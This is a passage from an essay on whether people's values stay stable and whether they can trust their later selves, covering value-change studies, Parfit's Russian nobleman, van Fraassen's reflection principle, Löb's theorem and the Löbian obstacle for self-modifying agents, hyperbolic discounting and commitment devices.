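Values are less stable in adolescence than in adulthood. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18 and found rank-order stability of only 0.30 to 0.56. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) surveyed a national sample of 3,962 people aged 25 to 75 and found that their value priorities were highly stable over three years. The exception was women's conservation values, whose stability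 peaked at age 50 and then declined.

These figures are hard to extend to a lifetime. If the correlation were 0.77 over every four years and the changes were independent, the correlation over forty years would be 0.77¹⁰, or about 0.07, and a person's values at 25 would barely predict her values at 65. That estimate is surely too low, because some of the apparent change is measurement error. People don't answer the same questions the same way twice, and these errors don't accumulate. If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8, a measured correlation of 0.69 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.86. Even that would shrink to 0.22 over forty years if the changes were independent. The studies are too short to show how far early changes reverse.

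The changes follow a pattern. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies, in different countries and with different measures, in which compatible values tended to change together and conflicting ones in opposite directions. Someone who comes to care more about power tends to care less about everyone's welfare, even if both values are rising on average in her age group. A young person could also look up how values tend to change with age. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* interprets its findings as socialization towards more inclusive priorities as people get older.

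The questionnaires measure broad priorities, which may not be what a person ultimately cares about. A socialist who gives up on revolution for charity work might have the same scores as before, although her younger self would call the change a betrayal. A parent who scores higher on security after having a child may have the same values as before but more to protect.

### Do people see it coming?

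People who don't expect their values to change have no reason to protect them. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some described how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The study compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds expected with the changes that 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people remembered changing a lot and expected to change relatively little.

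The mistake can cost money. Quoidbach and colleagues asked some participants how much they would pay to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and others how much they would pay now to see their favourite band of ten years ago. The first group would pay $129 on average, and the second $80. People seem to overpay for a future chance to satisfy a current taste, which they may have lost by then.

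Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues' study relies on people's memories of their past selves, and that data on actual change would make it easier to believe. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions of future change could be about right. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They compared their personality results with an independent sample of adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart, and the predictions fell short of the change in that sample too. They had no such comparison for values.

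Another objection is that people might just be reluctant to predict what they can't know, but this can't fully explain why they remember more change than they predict. Suppose your score on tradition is 4 and is equally likely to be 3 or 5 in ten years. Your best single guess is 4, so you predict no change even though you are certain to change by a point. Someone who remembers the past ten years knows which way she went and reports the whole point. The gap could then appear even if nobody believed that they had finished changing. But according to the social psychologist Leaf Van Boven, quoted in SciTechDaily, people don't believe that others have finished changing, and other people's futures are at least as hard to know.

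If the illusion is real, it undermines the simplest argument from people's passivity. Most twenty-year-olds make no effort to protect their values, which could mean that they have no drive to do so or that they see no threat. We can distinguish the two explanations only when people know that a change is likely.

### People who stop giving

Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have a practical reason to expect their values to change. *Empirical data on value drift*, a 2018 forum post by Joey Savoie, defines value drift as becoming less motivated over time to do altruistic things, and doesn't count switching from one cause to another. This definition is narrower than a change in what someone ultimately cares about.

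The post explains why the rate matters. Suppose you plan to give $1,000 to charity in eight years, and it grows by 5% a year to $1,477. If you have a 5% chance each year of losing interest for good, you have a 66% chance of still wanting to give it away, so the charity can expect $980. Giving the $1,000 today would be slightly better. If you put the money in a donor-advised fund, which can only pay out to charities, the charity gets the full $1,477. The post also argues that spending eight years building a career before moving to an altruistic job is a much worse plan if people often lose interest on the way.

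Savoie's data are a small, informal count, over five years, of people in a young movement that may attract temporary enthusiasts. Todd (2020), in *Review of 'value drift' estimates, and several new estimates*, collected later figures and warned that comparing them can be misleading because the samples include people with very different levels of engagement. For example, someone who stops after attending one meeting has given up something different from someone who stops after giving away half her income.

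The data also record what people did but not why. *Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift* distinguishes value drift, an internal change in a person's values or motivation, from lifestyle drift, in which changed circumstances make it harder to act on those values. A member who moves to a town with no other members and stops donating when her second child is born may care as much as she did before. Circumstances also change people's values, and people choose their circumstances partly because of their values, so a count of donations can't separate the two kinds of drift.

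The post's advice on guarding against both kinds of drift is still evidence that some ordinary people expect they may stop caring about something and want to prevent it. Other members of the movement object to the term "drift" because leaving a cause can be the right decision, and they prefer "dropping out."

### The nobleman and his wife

Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who takes much stronger precautions. He will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle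 age he changes his mind and asks for her consent.

His plan is unlike that of a smoker who asks a friend to withhold cigarettes, or of Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens. Addiction and extraordinary temptation cloud judgement, so the friend can reasonably ignore the smoker's later requests, but the middle-aged landowner is lucid. Parfit says that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. In Parfit's view, the wife can refuse only if she thinks the man asking is a later self who has replaced the man she made the promise to.

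Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this principle defeats the young man's own plan. If the middle-aged man is a different self, and nobody can bind anyone but himself, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. Beck adds that the wife is twenty years older too, so an earlier self may have made her promise and her marriage vows. Her husband also keeps many of the memories, traits and projects of the man she married, and she made her promise to the whole of him, so he keeps some right to release her.

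Beck questions whether the young Russian is entitled to bind his later self, but this doesn't cast doubt on his motive. He is a heuristic agent, with no utility function in the story and nothing he calculates, but he has Omohundro's reason for preserving his goals. He loves an ideal, foresees losing it, and uses the law and his wife to protect it.

He is also fictional, but people do things like this. Monks take lifelong vows, couples promise to love each other until death, and donors set up irrevocable trusts. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve their abilities. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as their ease with other people, than traits they considered less fundamental, such as memory. The drugs were hypothetical,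 but the reluctance is what one would expect from people who want to stay themselves.

People who want more protection than this find that it is expensive or unavailable. A will doesn't bind the person who makes it, since she can generally rewrite it at any time before she dies. Courts won't hold anyone to a contract never to change religion, and couples can divorce. Another person has to enforce most promises of this kind, and that person may change as well. (Contracts against one's own weakness of will, such as a bet on giving up smoking, are easier to arrange because the later self usually agrees with the goal.)

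People may also fail to defend their values when the change is gradual, even if they would have defended them against a sudden threat. In the essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He would still be very peaceful and could do a lot of good with the money, so he might accept. But he would then be slightly more willing to take a second pill, and so on, until he was someone the original Gandhi would have paid any amount not to become. Real changes in values rarely come as an offer that a person could refuse, and the person may not feel at any stage that they have lost anything important.

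### Changing on purpose

People also seek out changes to their values, which is harder to reconcile with a universal drive to preserve them. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), asks how you could rationally decide to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. You can't put a value on becoming a vampire because you don't know what it would be like, and afterwards you would have a vampire's preferences. Paul argues that having a first child is similar. Parents often say that they came to care about new things and that they couldn't have imagined this in advance.

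Under the standard expected-utility rule, a person who doesn't want children should give little weight to how much she would love a child once she had one, just as the chess robot ignores the value of checkers. Yet many people who feel lukewarm about children decide to have them, expecting their feelings to change. Paul suggests that they can choose based on whether they want to discover what their new preferences would be.

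Someone who thinks people preserve their goals can answer that parents-to-be already value something deeper, such as closeness or family life, and accept new attachments as a means to it. That is plausible for many of them. But if one can always find a deeper value that stayed the same, the claim that people preserve their goals becomes empty, just as the claim that everyone is a maximizer is empty if outcomes can be described finely enough. This answer needs independent evidence, such as the person having talked about wanting family life before she considered having a child.

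Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people for whom this answer doesn't seem to work. A student takes a music appreciation class to learn to love classical music. If she only wanted to impress people at parties, she could explain the class by values she already has. But she wants to value music for its own sake, and she can't yet say what is valuable about it, because that is what she hopes to learn. Callard argues that she acts on an imperfect grasp of a reason that she will understand fully only if she succeeds. An agent that judges every change by its current values can't do this, because it gives those values full authority, while the student regards hers as defective.

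People sometimes defend their values, sometimes give them up and sometimes try to replace them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a rule that would cover all of these cases, which is that a person making a decision should maximize a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves.

For the Russian, suppose that on a common scale the young man values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, and the middle-aged man values giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 6. Each gives weight *w* to his own values and 1 − *w* to the other's. The young man signs the document if

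10*w* > 6(1 − *w*)

which means *w* > 0.375. The older man leaves it alone if 10(1 − *w*) > 6*w*, which means *w* < 0.625.

| Weight on own values | Young man | Middle-aged man |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | keeps the land | gives it away |
| 0.5 | gives it away | gives it away |
| 0.8 | gives it away | keeps the land |

With equal weights, the two men agree, so the wife never has to refuse. When each gives most weight to his own values, they disagree as in Parfit's story. In the top row, each gives so much weight to the other's values that they swap positions.

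To solve the problem this way, people would have to settle two things, and most haven't. They would need weights, and a young man who could choose them would be tempted to choose ones that suit him. They would also need a scale on which the 10 and the 6 are comparable, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't supply because they fix each self's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. If the older man's numbers were twice as large, then with equal weights he would want the land back.

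### Was it drift or learning?

Whether the Russian should want protection depends on why he changes his mind. Suppose that he spends ten years among the peasants and concludes that small farms would leave them hungry, while a well-run estate with high wages would not. He still wants what he wanted at twenty, but the document now makes it harder to achieve. If he has instead just got used to living comfortably, the document stops him from abandoning his earlier aim, as he intended.

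One way to separate learning from value drift is to treat a person's wants as the product of her beliefs about the world and a rule that turns beliefs into wants. She has learned something if only her beliefs change, and her values have drifted if the rule changes. This works for an agent whose rule someone has written down, but nobody has written down the Russian's, and he can't look it up. At twenty he might have said that he wanted the peasants to own land, or that he wanted them to live well, without having had to choose between the two. His later decision to keep the estate is a change of values if he wanted them to own land and a result of learning if he wanted them to live well, and his behaviour at twenty fits both.

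He could count a change as learning if his younger self would have agreed to it, given the same information and time to think. But ten years among the peasants could change the young man's values as well as inform him. The test would also reject many changes that most people are glad of. A boy who despises foreigners might reject every argument for liking them and come to like them only by living next door to some.

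His older self is no better a judge. Most people approve of the values they currently have, so a convert to a cult would approve of the change in his values as readily as someone who had grown wiser.

A more promising test is how the change came about. People distrust changes that come from exhaustion, flattery, drugs or isolation from friends, and trust those that come from evidence, argument and long acquaintance. This is roughly how a sensible friend would judge the Russian, and it identifies the worst cases. But comfort and self-interest can also change people's values by making some arguments more persuasive. A landowner who stands to lose his estate will find the case for well-run estates unusually persuasive, though he may still be right about it.

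Experiments suggest that people often skip these tests and judge by the result. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they consider morally good, and that their own moral values influence what they take another person's true self to be. Similarly, Riis and colleagues found that when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were, participants became more interested in it and were no longer reluctant to alter fundamental traits.

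If that is how people decide, a socialist friend will say that the Russian has been corrupted and a fellow landowner will say that he has grown up, and neither has a method that could persuade the other. The Russian has no such method either, yet at twenty he has to decide how tightly to restrict his later judgement. If he rules it out entirely, he can't correct his mistakes about farming, but if he leaves it unrestricted, nothing will hold him to his ideals once he stops wanting to keep them.

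## Can people trust their own later judgement and choices?

The young Russian distrusts the man he will become because he expects that man to want different things. But people also doubt their later selves when they expect to want the same things. A woman writing a thesis may doubt her later beliefs, fearing that a discouraging supervisor will have convinced her by spring that the thesis is worthless. Or she may doubt her later choices, expecting to believe in the thesis as much as ever and to watch television anyway.

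### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for how your present beliefs should relate to your later ones. Philosophers call it the reflection principle:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = *r*) = *r*

Cr₀(A) is your confidence now that a claim A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cr₁(A) is your confidence in A at a later time, and the bar means "on the supposition that". Suppose you learn today only that on Friday you will be 80% confident that a certain candidate will win an election. By this rule, you should be 80% confident now.

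You usually don't know what you will believe on Friday, but the rule still applies. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) explains that your confidence today should then equal the average of your possible confidence levels on Friday, weighted by how likely you think each is. If you think you are equally likely to be 80% or 40% confident on Friday, you should be 60% confident today. This is sensible if you expect to learn something by then. If you could tell that Friday's news would on average make you more confident, you could become more confident now.

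Van Fraassen uses a bookmaker to argue for the rule. Suppose a voter thinks there is an even chance that she will be 80% confident on Friday that the candidate will win. But her present confidence in a win, supposing she does become 80% confident, is only 50%. A bookmaker who knows these numbers, and nothing about the election, can offer her three bets.

- On Monday, he pays her $50 for a ticket that obliges her to pay him $100 if the candidate wins. If she isn't 80% confident on Friday, they cancel the sale.
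- Also on Monday, they bet $15 at even odds on whether she will be 80% confident on Friday. She wins if she is.
- On Friday, if she is 80% confident, she buys the ticket back for $80.

Each bet looks fair to her when she makes it. If she reaches 80%, she loses $30 on the ticket and wins $15 on the side bet. If she doesn't, they cancel the sale and she loses $15 on the side bet. She is $15 poorer either way. In general, for a ticket worth $1, she loses *d*(*r* − *n*), where *r* is her later confidence, *d* is the probability she now gives to reaching it, and *n* is her present confidence on the supposition that she will reach it. If *n* is larger than *r*, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet.

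### When it is sane to reject the rule

The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain you are about to take it, the reflection principle implies that you should already be 99% confident that you can fly, which is absurd.

The bookmaker can still take your money. Before you take the drug, he pays you a few cents for a ticket that obliges you to pay him $100 if you can fly. Once the drug has made you almost certain that you can, he sells the ticket back to you for $99. But it would be foolish to protect yourself by becoming more confident now that you can fly. It would be better to give your wallet to a friend before you take the drug.

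William Talbott's example relies on ordinary forgetting rather than a drug. You are eating spaghetti tonight, but you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you eat spaghetti at one dinner in ten. You will then be 10% confident that you had spaghetti tonight. By the rule that your current confidence should match the confidence you expect to have later, you should now be only 10% confident that you are eating spaghetti.

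Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the Sirens. He generalised the principle and defended it without relying on the bookmaker. Christensen thought the bookmaker argument was flawed because bets made at different times show only that an earlier and a later self disagree, which is no more a fault than a disagreement between two people. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences if her earlier and later beliefs fitted together no better than those of two strangers.

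Briggs limits the rule to people who are certain that the evidence they receive will be true and that they will revise their beliefs by conditionalization, the standard method. Under conditionalization, when you learn E, your confidence in A becomes what it previously was on the supposition of E. The drug and the forgotten dinner both violate Briggs's conditions, so neither is a counterexample to the limited rule.

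But hardly anyone is certain of both, so Briggs adds a correction for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = *r*) = *r* − *D*

Here *D* is how much you expect *r* to exceed the confidence that true evidence, properly weighed, would give you. In an example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, your friend Persi is a magician so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows how the coin landed. If he doesn't, he will guess and be right half the time. So if he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. You know that you will be certain, so you should mark that certainty down by 0.05. In the case of the drug, the correction removes nearly all of the 99%.

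A person can correct for her later errors only if she knows which way she tends to err. A builder who has finished every job late can discount the confidence he will feel next week about finishing on time. If he thinks he is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful, the errors cancel and he should follow the original rule. Briggs regards this as a lucky coincidence, because it results from the builder's ignorance of how he will err and gives him no reason to trust his judgement.

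The formula also doesn't tell people how to work out the correction. In Briggs's example, an agnostic is considering a PhD programme in which every professor thinks that people may choose what to believe. She expects that enrolling would make her 90% confident that God exists. If she thinks the programme would ruin her standards of evidence, she should ignore that later opinion. If she thinks it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, she should already take the opinion seriously. She faces the Russian's question of whether a change would be corruption or learning, and she has to answer it before she can work out *D*.

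Briggs concludes that the bookmaker can profit from either incoherence or self-doubt. Believing both a claim and its opposite is incoherent, but someone who suspects that her beliefs are or will be incoherent is only doubting herself, and she may have good evidence for it. The person about to take LSQ loses money because she correctly predicts that she will be irrational.

People apply something like the corrected rule without doing the arithmetic. They sleep on a decision because they expect to see it more clearly in the morning, and they hand over their car keys before they start drinking. This works when the bad state is easy to recognise in advance, but less well with a discouraging supervisor, whose influence may feel like good advice the whole time.

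### Löb's theorem

A reasoner that never forgot anything, took no drugs and made no mistakes would have none of these problems. But if it accepted only what it could prove, logic would create a different problem for it.

Consider a formal system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic with rules for deriving theorems from them. A reasoner that relies on it would like to be able to prove that the system is reliable, or at least to prove, for any particular sentence P, "if P has a proof, then P is true". That looks like a modest thing to ask. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove this about P only if it can prove P itself. In symbols, where □P means "P has a proof":

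□(□P → P) → □P

To see why, take any P for which the system proves "if P has a proof, then P". A standard technique gives a sentence S equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". The argument then has five steps.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S has one. But S amounts to "if S has a proof, then P", so the system can put the two together and prove P.
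2. The system can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if S has a proof, then P has a proof".
3. By our assumption, it also proves "if P has a proof, then P". Joining this to step 2, it proves "if S has a proof, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S.
5. By step 1, it can therefore prove P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can't do that, so it can't rule out that it contains a proof of 0 = 1, which means that it can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. (The program that takes the five-dollar bill instead of the ten is another victim of Löb's theorem.)

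### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, asked what this means for an agent that can build a successor or rewrite itself. Suppose the agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. Before it can build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, it has to prove that building that successor is safe.

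An agent that builds a successor knows that the successor will do an act *b* only after finding a proof that *b* is safe. The agent doesn't know which acts those will be, so it needs a guarantee that, for any *b*, if "*b* is safe" has a proof, then *b* is safe. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this for every act could also prove that every act is safe, including the disastrous ones. A consistent agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

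An agent can safely build a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own if it can prove from its own axioms that the weaker ones are reliable. That successor can then approve only a successor weaker than itself, so each generation can prove less than the one before. With ten levels of axioms, the line ends after ten generations.

An agent could avoid the problem by checking each of its successor's acts in advance, but only if the successor were no cleverer than the agent. In a paper introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's acts in detail, it would already be as smart. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and call reasoning of this kind *Vingean reflection*. A chess beginner reasons this way when she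 is sure that a grandmaster will beat her but can't predict the grandmaster's moves.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They defend the model as the best one available for abstract reasoning, and add that expected-utility maximization doesn't reflect the Vingean principle. This complicates the dissolution argument, according to which the problems come from treating agents as expected-utility maximizers. The Löbian obstacle comes from a different idealization, an agent that won't act without a proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport make the same distinction in *Understanding Trust* (2025), and credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities.

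### Self-trust without proof

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that reasons this way about mathematics. It gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and improves these probabilities over time. The design resembles a stock market in which a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, and the share's price is the sentence's probability. Very roughly, the main requirement is that no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and can lose only a limited amount will make unlimited profits.

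This gives the algorithm a form of self-trust. If today's prices were predictably lower than next year's, a trader could buy now, sell next year, and repeat this with one sentence after another. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader can do this forever, which protects it from the kind of exploitation the voter faced from the bookmaker. Today's prices therefore have to take account of its later prices.

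To trust its later judgement, a reasoner needs more than an expectation that its later confidence will, on average, equal its current confidence. Suppose it is 50% confident of a sentence, and expects to be 90% confident later if the sentence is false and 10% confident if it is true. Its expected later confidence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches its current confidence, but it expects its later opinion to favour the wrong answer in both cases. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a stronger result for its algorithm. On the supposition that its later probability for a sentence will be above some number, the algorithm's current probability for the sentence is at least about that number.

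"About" is needed because the algorithm can access its later beliefs only with limited precision. Exact access would cause a problem with the sentence "next year the algorithm will give this sentence a probability below one half". If next year's probability will be one half or more, the sentence is false, so on that supposition the algorithm would have to disagree with its later self. It avoids this by slightly blurring the one-half cut-off.

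The theorem describes what happens in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. Unlike people, the algorithm also meets something like Briggs's two conditions by construction, because its later version is the same algorithm after more computation and more proofs, and no drug like LSQ can distort its judgement.

The obstacle doesn't affect people in its strict form, because they don't refuse to act until they have a proof. A mathematician who uses the axioms of arithmetic can't prove from them that they are consistent. She trusts them anyway, because generations of mathematicians have used them without finding a contradiction and because they are plainly true of the numbers as she pictures them. If someone found a contradiction, she would be shocked and would look for an axiom to change. She wouldn't conclude that every sentence is true, even though in ordinary logic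 every sentence follows from a contradiction.

The LessWrong post *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that nobody can confidently act on a proof unless they already believe, outside the logic, that whatever the logic proves is true. This belief also covers proofs that other agents find in the same logic, so the post concludes that the Löbian obstacle disappears.

However, the successor has this outside belief too, and may reason with both the logic and the belief that the logic is reliable. Together these prove more than the logic alone, but the first agent's outside belief covers only the logic. To trust everything its successor might conclude, the first agent would need a further belief that this larger set of assumptions is reliable, then another belief about the set that results, and so on. People seem to manage without this series of beliefs. Either they have some general form of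 trust that logicians haven't captured, or they seldom meet a case in which the missing beliefs matter.

People may be able to trust their later judgement partly because they change their ways of thinking slowly, a few times in a life, among friends who may notice when something has gone wrong. Suppose each major change has a 99.9% chance of leaving a person's judgement sound. After ten such changes, the chance that it is still sound is 99%. After a thousand, it is 37%. That level of reliability is good enough for an ordinary life, but it would be far too low for a mind that rewrote itself every day.

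### Trusting yourself to choose

So far trust has meant believing what your later self will believe. Demski and colleagues instead say that an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity. By this definition a causal reasoner doesn't trust his later self. If he learned that someone was going to predict his choice in Newcomb's problem, he would want to turn himself, before she made the prediction, into a person who takes one box.

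Demski and colleagues look for agents that would not want to modify themselves. They study updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. They prove that one version of this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because that version chooses its plan for every situation in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust.

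Another version decides one situation at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask the agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. Let *g* be the probability it gives to pressing green on the other turn. Its expected payoff is 10*g* dollars for green and 5(1 − *g*) for red, so it presses red if *g* is below one third. An agent that starts with a low *g* can therefore press red both times, which confirms its estimate but gets it $5 instead of $10. To prove that this version trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never fails in this way. They call that assumption unjustifiable and suggest some replacements.

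A person on a diet can be in the same position. If she is sure she will give up by Friday, she eats dessert on Monday, because skipping it would deprive her of a pleasure and gain her almost nothing. If she expected to last the month, skipping it would be worthwhile. Her memory is fine, but on Monday she can't control what she will choose on Friday.

### Why preferences reverse

She may have good reason to expect to give up. In the 1980s the psychologist James Mazur found that a simple formula fitted the choices of pigeons between sooner and later rewards, and researchers have since fitted it to people:

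V = A / (1 + *k*D)

In the pattern psychologists call hyperbolic discounting, V is the present value of a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D, and *k* measures impatience.

Suppose *k* is 0.1 a day, and a woman can have $50 on day 30 or $80 on day 40. On day 0 the $50 is worth 50/(1 + 3) = 12.5 to her and the $80 is worth 80/(1 + 4) = 16, so she plans to wait for the $80. On day 30 the $50 is worth 50 and the $80, still ten days away, is worth 80/2 = 40, so she takes the $50.

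| Day | Value of $50 on day 30 | Value of $80 on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| 23.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 27 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| 30 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

To find when she changes her mind, let *x* be the number of days left before the $50 arrives. She values the two equally when 50/(1 + 0.1*x*) = 80/(2 + 0.1*x*). This gives 100 + 5*x* = 80 + 8*x*, so *x* is about 6.7.

Impatience alone doesn't cause this. Suppose another woman values a reward 3% less for each day she has to wait. A ten-day wait always multiplies a reward's value by 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so she always values the $80 as much as $59 ten days earlier, and she waits for it. If the rate were 5%, the $80 would be worth about $48 to her, and she would plan from the start to take the $50. At either rate, she can trust herself to do what she planned.

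A trader can take money from the woman whose preference reverses, much as he could from people who gave the Allais answers. She will pay a dollar on day 0 to exchange the claim to $50 for the claim to $80, and another on day 30 to change back.

Some apparent hyperbolic discounting may be caution. Peter Sozou, in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), showed that a person should discount by this formula if there is a constant risk that a promised reward will fall through and she is unsure, in a particular way, how large the risk is. But if she reached day 30 with both offers intact, she would lower her estimate of the risk, and in this example her *k* would fall from 0.1 to 0.025. The $80 would then be worth 80/1.25 = 64, so she would still wait for it. Caution can therefore explain her discounting on day 0, but not why she takes the $50 on day 30.

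Experiments on money may also miss the reversals, because people who can save and borrow needn't spend a payment on the day it arrives. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, found little sign of reversal when people chose between payments, but much more when they divided tedious work between now and later.

### Paying to restrict yourself

If people foresee that they will reverse their choices, some of them should want to be stopped. Economists have tested this by offering commitment devices. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen present and former customers an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so the lock was its only advantage, yet 202 customers (28%) opened one.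 After a year, the savings of the customers who received the offer, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group.

Women whose survey answers showed a reversal like the one above were more likely to open the account, which suggests that some of them knew about their impatience. Some customers may instead have wanted a locked account so they could politely refuse relatives who asked for money.

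In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which they could deposit money for six months. If they then passed a urine test for nicotine, they got the money back. Otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference was still there in surprise tests a year after the start. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 divided by 0.11).

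Refusing a contract isn't always a mistake. A smoker who doubts that he will manage to stop may expect only to lose his deposit, and a saver may need the money if a child falls ill. But others presumably refused because they thought they could manage without a contract, and some of them were wrong.

People can also sign up for a commitment and be worse off, as Anett John found in *When Commitment Fails* (2020). She offered low-income people in the Philippines an account with regular deposits and a penalty, which they set themselves, for stopping. About a quarter of them accepted. The offer raised savings considerably on average, but 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty. Her data best supported the explanation that they had chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. People who seemed fully aware of their impatience were less likely to accept the offer, probably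 because they could see that the penalty wouldn't keep them saving.

To choose a penalty, a person has to predict how strong the temptation will be. The defaulters trusted their later selves a little too much, even as they tried to guard against them. A penalty therefore can't completely remove a person's need to trust herself, unless someone else designs it.

### Plans and resolutions

Most people never sign a contract like these and still carry out many of their plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains how in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A plan spares people from deciding again, as on the walk to buy soap, and lets them coordinate what they do today with what they will do next month. A man who has decided to spend August in Lisbon can book his flights now and leave the other details open. To keep to his plan, he needs only a habit of not reopening the decision,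 not a belief that he would judge it well if he reopened it in July. He can assess this habit by how well it works over many plans.

Habit doesn't explain why he should stick to a plan when he notices a temptation and would rather give in. In a later essay, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman suggests that a tempted person should consider how he will feel at the end. The woman with two rewards prefers the $50 on day 30, but she knows that on day 40 she will be glad if she waited and sorry if she didn't. This gives her a reason to wait that doesn't depend on what she wants on day 30.

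Bratman's test doesn't help with every kind of distrust. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You needn't drink it to keep the money, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to, and if you know that tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to. By Bratman's test you shouldn't drink it, because you would regret it afterwards, so you can't form the intention and don't get the million. Parfit's traveller fails to get his lift for the same reason, since a selfish man who paid the driver would later wish he had kept the money. Bratman's account explains how people resist temptation, but a person whose choices others are predicting needs something else, such as a conscience.

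Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) is more concerned with temptations that change what a person thinks. A smoker who has quit may go to a party and sincerely conclude that one cigarette would do no harm. Holton says that the smoker is weak-willed because he gives up his resolution too easily. Defining weakness of will as acting against your better judgement would exclude this case, because at that moment his judgement favours the cigarette. For Holton, a resolution is an intention you form to defeat desires you expect to have, and it is meant to stop you from reconsidering when those desires arrive.

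The smoker is in much the same position as the person about to take LSQ. He can predict on Monday that he will have a persuasive opinion on Saturday, and he can decide in advance to give it no weight. He will still have the opinion on Saturday, but if the resolution works he won't act on it.

This takes effort, and Holton drew on experiments in which people who had used their self-control on one task had less of it for the next. But when 23 laboratories repeated one of these experiments together in 2016, they found almost no effect. The replication casts doubt on the idea that willpower runs out with use, but not on Holton's claim about what resolutions are for.

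People also sometimes need to abandon a resolution. The Russian's document would hold whatever he learned about farming, but a person can drop a resolution for a good enough reason. But people who are tempted also find reasons to give in. A runner who has resolved to finish a marathon feels a pain in her knee after twenty miles. It might be an injury that should stop her, or the sort of pain she made the resolution to get through, and she has to decide which while she is exhausted and wants to stop.

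## What happens to people's values when their picture of the world changes?

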